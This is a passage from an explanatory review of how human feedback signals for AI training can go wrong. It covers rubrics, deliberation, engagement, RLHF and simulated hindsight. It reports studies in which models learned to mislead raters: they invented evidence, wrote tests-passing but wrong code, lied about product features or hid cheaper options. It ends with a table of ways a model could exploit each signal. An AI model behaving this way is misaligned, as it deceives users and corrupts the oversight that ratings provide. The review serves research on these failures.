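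The 2024 paper did not train a model on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model released the same year without an accompanying paper, marks which parts of its answers draw on which values. However, a language model generated the values in its training data, so it does not test whether values from interviews make a better model. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to have crowd workers evaluate such a model, but the grant's final report gives no results.

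In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) still use the moral graph as a main example of how to represent values. They describe this type of approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and ask whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations.

### Rubrics and overall preferences

A rubric is a less personal way to spell out what makes an answer good. Experts list criteria in advance, and raters award or deduct points for each one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with overall preferences by having 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a court brief.

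The researchers needed outputs whose quality ranking they already knew, so they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level, varying how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance they asked for. For each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level with a rubric or compared the three outputs in pairs.

| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
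|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the higher-level output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Match with the intended order after pooling the lawyers (1 is perfect) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Preferences recovered the intended order much better and took less than half the time, even though each comparison involved two documents and each rubric score only one. The first row better reflects how well a single lawyer did. Pooling makes preferences look almost perfect because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each has a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

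Much of this success may come from length, since the higher-level outputs were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse the length difference and had some of the lawyers make 300 further comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that estimate applied to the full 16.9-point advantage (66.9% versus 50%), about 6 points would remain, giving a success rate near 56%.

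The estimate assumes that the better output gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter. It also doesn't show that the lawyers were biased, because a thorough legal analysis often needs more words. But 1.9 minutes is a short time to compare two pieces of legal work, and Yang and colleagues accept that part of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer output. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to favour length as well as thoroughness.

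The rubrics may have failed because they measured something other than what distinguished the levels. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. An intermediate answer can mention every point on a checklist but handle them with less insight. The experiment shows that these rubrics missed the differences the researchers had created, but a rubric written to capture depth and nuance might have done better. Developers can also use a rubric to see what an answer lacks, which they cannot learn from a preference.

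### Written justifications

Developers can leave the criteria open and ask raters to justify each choice in their own words. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five raters per task chose between two chat answers and wrote down why. Every rater had to write a justification, so the dataset can't show whether doing so improved the choice.

The researchers tested whether the justifications improved a reward model. They trained one version to write a comparison of the two answers and then name the better one, as the raters had done, and another to name only the better answer. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers, the version trained on justifications scored 88.1 and the one trained on choices alone scored 90.0. A standard reward model, which scores each answer separately, reached 91.5 with the same pairs.

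The researchers suggest that a model can work out for itself why an answer is better, and that this is more effective than imitating people's explanations. The scores by category only partly support this. The version trained on justifications did much worse on mathematics and code (84.9 against 90.9), but slightly better on difficult comparisons of general chat answers (82.2 against 80.0), which most resembled its training data. That two-point gain could be due to chance. The experiment used fewer than 7,000 tasks, and the researchers say that more structured explanations might give a different result.

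Reasons can take a simpler form. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of routes taken by a simulated robot, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" for the preferred route. Their reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags by minimizing

total loss = choice loss + 0.2 × tag loss + 0.001 × penalty for large or jumpy rewards

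The tags affect the reward only indirectly. Training the network to predict them encourages it to represent features such as the distance to an obstacle, but the formula doesn't directly give a higher score to a route tagged "safe clearance". In simulation, a robot trained on both the learned reward and the ordinary task reward reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for one trained on the task reward alone. The learned reward also drew on people's choices, so this comparison doesn't show how much the tags contributed.

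### Revising views in a group

People who give reasons to a group may also hear reasons they had not considered. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the program combines the predicted rankings as in an election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The program drafts revised statements, and the members rank those and choose between the original winner and the revised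 one. A round takes about 15 minutes.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Members approved of the statements more after the round of criticism, and groups ended less divided than they began.

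The statements revised after criticism gave minority views more weight than their numbers warranted, but people's own positions tended to move towards the majority. Members of the minority may have heard better arguments, or may have felt outnumbered. In a replication with a representative UK sample, Tessler and colleagues found that different groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. If people had only conformed, groups with opposite majorities should have moved in opposite directions. Shared arguments could explain the common shift, but so could a slant in the statements, since the same AI wrote them for every group.

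Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic, Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not want people to structure deliberation around consensus. A model trained to write statements that everyone will accept may learn to be vague. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that an earlier project, where members of the public voted on rules for a chatbot, produced ones such as "The AI should be fun".

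Later work describes how people's limited time and interest constrain deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI was running it. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That saves time, but the people represented have not reconsidered anything themselves. The result is a prediction of their considered judgment, which they would have to review before anyone could say they stand by it.

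### Whether invented reasons are worth having

People may invent their reasons after they have chosen, and the reasons they give may favour whatever is easy to put into words. The students who analysed their liking for posters seem to have done this, and raters in Wu's choice-blindness experiment justified answers they had rejected. Splitting a judgment into criteria does not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues cite research on essay marking which found that a marker's overall impression affects the scores for separate criteria, so a detailed set of scores may only repeat that impression.

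Raters' spoken explanations helped He and colleagues predict choices on new pairs. Explanations unconnected to the raters' preferences would not have helped, so the objection goes too far if it means that stated reasons contain no information.

Edelman and colleagues argue that people can inspect and contest values once someone has stated them. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings look like a difference in taste. If the first group says free speech helps people find the truth, and the second says some speech threatens people's safety, each can examine the other's claim.

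This reply works even for some invented reasons. Suppose a rater picks an answer that tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, mainly because it is well written, and then explains that chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack. The explanation is true and is a good reason to train a model to give that answer, even though it isn't what moved the rater. A developer needs the real causes of raters' choices to predict what they will choose, but can use any reason that survives scrutiny to decide how a model should behave. The reply is weaker for matters of taste, where there may be nothing to check.

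Contesting a reason also achieves little unless someone acts on the objection. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card objected, and the card stayed the same. No one can contest a quality that no rater managed to write down. Edelman and colleagues warn that when values come out of long conversations with an AI, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they merely accepted. Their warning is about values recorded as plain text, but it applies equally to a card that GPT-4 wrote and a participant approved.

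To check whether a card describes the person who approved it, a developer could use it to predict that person's choices between new answers a few weeks later. The developer would also predict those choices from a card that a different participant approved for the same case. If the other participant's card predicts them just as well, the interview probably recorded something most people would agree to, and little about what this person values.

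## What models learn from each signal

A signal that is right about most answers can still teach a model bad habits, because training can push the model towards the answers that the signal gets wrong.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this can happen on an online platform whose owners only want to please its users. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

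Their model describes a person looking through posts or videos one at a time. The person has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a long-run self, which looks ahead. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the long-run self decides whether to stay. The model uses four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the long-run self while it is still interested.
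- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the long-run self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call moreishness.

The long-run self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then continues for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs the person W. So

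expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the long-run self foresees this and the person doesn't visit. The table gives examples with W set to 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
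| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In each of the last three rows, the user looks at ten items on average, so a platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the rows apart. If the platform can change only how moreish its content is, visits are longest at the point where the user gains nothing. Making the content any more moreish causes the user to quit, with no earlier drop in use to indicate a problem.

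Kleinberg and colleagues prove that there are only two ways maximizing engagement can leave users worse off than they could be. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it may hold people's interest for longer but have less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement nearly maximizes users' benefit. Some moreishness can even help, when the more moreish content is also the content people value more.

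The model applies less directly to preference labels than to signals such as further questions and return visits, because a rater who picks one of two answers doesn't decide whether to keep reading. A chat assistant that ended every answer by hinting at a surprising detail would raise p. One that spread a simple answer over four messages would raise q and lower v. The researchers suggest checking engagement data with small surveys, for example by asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed.

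The claim that users are worse off depends on which self's preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counted too, the extra items would not be a pure loss. Their choice is reasonable for someone who wishes they had eaten fewer chips, but it is less safe as a general rule, since Huck Finn's long-run self resolved to hand Jim over.

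### A recommender trained on rushed choices

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name suggesting that they belonged either to the participant's own group or to another one, and randomly assigned participants to choose with or without time pressure. Participants favoured films recommended by their own group, and did so more strongly when rushed. A recommender algorithm trained on the rushed choices was also more biased against the other group than one trained on the unrushed choices.

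An algorithm can spread a bias more widely than the people it learned from. It groups items by the features in its data, so if people unfairly pass over some recommendations from another group, it may rank all of that group's recommendations lower. It also pools data across users, so it can pass one person's bias on to another. Because it averages over many choices, its output can clearly show a bias that was too faint to detect in the choices themselves. A reward model similarly averages over raters, so a slight shared preference for longer answers could become a consistent one.

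Agan and colleagues also studied two Facebook algorithms. In the United States, the News Feed, which learns partly from quick reactions to posts, ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for how much users said they wanted to see each post. In India, it did the same with posts by friends of another religion. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, which learns from more deliberate decisions about whom to befriend. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the film experiment is better evidence that haste matters.

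The film experiment is the closest available test of training on quick and slower choices, but it concerns a bias that most people would reject if they noticed it. By contrast, a rater who prefers a friendly answer at first glance may still prefer it an hour later. For convenience, Agan and colleagues call the slower decisions "preferences", but they accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. Agan (2025) registered further online experiments under the same title in July.

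### Models that became more convincing but not more accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF could make a model better at persuading raters without making it better at the task. The study used small models with about seven billion parameters. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

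The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the model's answers and 10 students to judge its programs, from both before and after training. The people judging answers had three minutes for each one and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The false positive rates in the table come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

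| Reward used in training | Change in raters' approval | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: a reward model trained on general chat comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the reward model trained on general chat comparisons.

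After training, the question-answering model still invented evidence, but did so more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on running a few simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before training was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but often failed the rater's first test.

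Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so these results do not show that haste was the cause. The ratings behind the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% came from people who had no time limit and were asked to do their best. The general chat comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and the programming reward came from automatic tests. The three- and ten-minute limits applied only when raters judged the models' work for the study.

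Those limits may still have raised the error rates. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed. But raters used the full three minutes on the model's answers from both before and after its training, so they were not working faster on the later answers.

In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. The models became correct more often, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

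### What was wrong with the rewards

A later reanalysis of the original code found that the question-answering experiment had given the model little chance to learn the right answers (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether the argument was true. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o classified this excerpt as insufficient to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases.

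Under these conditions, a model can earn a higher reward only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it regardless.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, even though the reward still came from a model trained on general chat preferences. So a reward model trained on such preferences can favour correct answers when it has the information to recognize them.

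When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again while keeping the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model, the way it was prompted, or both, as well as on the missing text.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said they limited the information on purpose because real raters often can't check long documents. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, but a weaker one to hide most of it from the model that has to answer, since a developer would normally want that model to read the document.

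The reanalysis leaves some of the original findings untested. Chandna and colleagues found the same missing passage in the reward behind the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, but did not retrain a model with that reward. They also did not ask people to judge the corrected models. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the prompts had been cut short, but did not repeat the training.

Both groups accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is a possible example. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) also cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs.

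### Simulated hindsight

A developer can remove some of the reward for a convincing falsehood by letting raters see what happened after a conversation. Real consequences may take months to appear, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm to collect their ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used an AI model to simulate the consequences before the rater compared two conversations.

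Their main task was shopping. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and prefers to pay less. The chatbot can see a table of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's utility follows a simple rule:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one

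In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution is not specified. Buying C gives a utility of 1,438/1,438 = 1, buying A gives 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B gives −1 if it lacks 8K. A chatbot trained on ratings given before the outcome said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained with simulated hindsight recommended C.

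Liang and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of rating with two formulas. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and s the facts about the products. EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what the customer does next, given those facts. Then

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the simulator's information P(s | w)

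The customer's state of mind, z, appears in both formulas because it affects what they buy. In the first formula, it also affects what they expect to happen, so the chatbot can raise the foresight value by creating false hopes. In the second, the expected outcome depends on w, the information given to the simulator, which can leave out the conversation.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest chatbot says that television A has 8K, and the customer buys it, 90% sure that the claim is true. The purchase would be worth 1 if A were the cheapest television with 8K, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1 because A lacks 8K. Training on foresight would therefore reward a lie that training on hindsight would penalize.

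How much time a simulation needs to cover depends on how quickly later consequences stop mattering. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error shrinks exponentially as the simulation covers more time. For example, if each day counts 10% less than the day before, a simulation that stops after a week could miss up to 43% of the total possible value, while one that stops after 30 days could miss about 4%.

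### Results with simulated and real customers

The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task from an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better conversation. The ratings made before the outcome differed from the hindsight ratings in what the simulated rater knew, and were not quick labels from hurried people.

Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on comparisons made before the outcome. Simulated customers rated it 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. When the model was trained on comparisons made with hindsight, its rating fell to 0.41, but average utility rose to 0.18. Average utility was nearly as high, at 0.12, when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

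They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person decided what to buy in one imaginary shopping scenario, then rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the required feature, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product.

| Measure | Trained without hindsight | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
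| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same rating before the outcome, so a developer relying on that rating would have had no reason to prefer either. The whole study, including the second rating, took about five minutes, so people changed their minds because they had learned a fact, not because they had thought for longer.

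Participants also knew what they were supposed to want, because the researchers had given them a requirement. If a user asks whether to leave a job, the simulator has to predict both what will happen and how the user will feel about it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages would need more elaborate simulations, and that people can value the same outcome differently.

The evidence that the AI can stand in for human raters is encouraging but limited. In a separate study, the AI's choice between two shops matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%, and all ten involved shopping with a clear requirement.

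The hindsight-trained chatbot also learned to mislead customers by leaving out cheaper options. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied to learn that the racks were adjustable. The utility was 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer never found out about the $770 dishwasher.

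This happened because raters in that version learned only about the product they had bought. Showing them all the products, as another tested version did, would remove the reward for hiding a better one. Showing every option is easy with three dishwashers, but nobody can list every alternative to a piece of career advice.

A simulator's mistakes can also affect training. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't use persuasive language to make it predict a better outcome. But if the simulator always predicted that expensive laptops last longer, the chatbot could still learn to recommend them.

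### Giving less weight to labels that look irrational

A developer can also keep the quick labels and try to discount the bad ones. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a number β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

When β is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When β is close to 0, the choice is treated as almost random and has little effect on the rewards. Developers usually give every label the same β. Horter and colleagues instead calculate it for each label as

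β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where D is the estimated probability that a cognitive bias influenced the label, θ is the threshold at which doubt starts to count heavily, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around it.

Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. A label with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. If three raters pick a biased answer and one picks a sound answer, ordinary training puts the sound answer's reward 1.1 below the biased answer's. With the new weights, it is about 3.6 above.

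An AI model decides which labels look biased. The researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking for one dataset and a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for the other. They chose k and θ by checking the results against known answers. Where the smaller model tended to get a kind of bias backwards, they reversed its scores, using 20 examples with known answers for each kind.

The questions came from research on reasoning errors. One describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The researchers generated the labels for these experiments instead of collecting them from people, and the biased answer usually won by three to one.

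In the larger dataset, a model trained on these labels in the ordinary way gave the sound answer 1.8% of the time. With the new weights, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training. The method worked well only for biases the judge could recognize. The judge was right more than 85% of the time on 21 kinds of bias, and the results for those improved by more than 80 percentage points. For four kinds, it did little better than chance, and the results improved by one point at most.

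In another test, the generated labels were split evenly between sound and biased answers, so overall they did not indicate which was better. The method still raised the share of sound answers from 47.9% to 82.7%. That improvement must have come from the judge, so a model trained this way learns largely from an AI's opinion about which human labels to believe.

This is defensible for the Linda question because probability theory provides an independent standard. It would be much harder to defend if the judge decided that raters who preferred a gentle answer for a grieving user had fallen for its framing. In the example above, such a judge could overrule three of the four raters, and there would be no independent standard to reveal the mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and say they apply the method only where long-running psychological experiments have shown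 that people make less rational choices.

Earlier work adjusted β using clicks, the time spent on a label or the predicted difficulty of the comparison. The newer method instead considers which answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common mistake on a difficult question keeps their full weight. This avoids discarding a good label just because the question was hard, but it also gives the judge more power over the result.

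### How a model could exploit each signal

Random label errors, like most of those in Wu's experiments, give a model little to exploit. But when many raters make the same mistake, the model learns to produce more of the kind of answer they wrongly favor.

In the table, an untimed label is a preference label from a rater who had no time limit but may still have answered quickly. The risk for assisted labels is inferred from experiments in which raters adopted an assistant's mistakes, and the risk for stated values is inferred from how loosely a values card can describe what someone meant. The two training experiments, by Wen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, used different tasks and models, so the table can't be used to rank the signals.

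| Signal | What it rewards | How a model could exploit it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick label | Answers that look good on a first reading | Agree with the user, sound confident and leave errors where few raters will look | Mostly inference; Agan and colleagues trained a film recommender on rushed choices |
| Untimed label | Answers that pass whatever checks the rater chooses to make | Invent evidence that is hard to check | Training experiment by Wen and colleagues, with the flaws that Chandna and colleagues found |
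| Assisted label | Answers that still look right after the rater has seen the assistant's evidence or verdict | Make mistakes that the assistant also makes | Inference from experiments on raters |
| Debate verdict | Answers that survive an opponent's objections | Make errors too subtle for the opponent to explain briefly; as the opponent, quibble over wording | The quibbling comes from a training experiment by Kenton and colleagues with an AI judge; the subtle errors are an inference |
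| Hindsight rating | Advice followed by an outcome that the rater likes | Hide better options that the rater will never hear about | Training experiment by Liang and colleagues with simulated raters |
| Stated value | Answers that appear to fit what people say they care about | Use the language of the value without acting on it | Inference |
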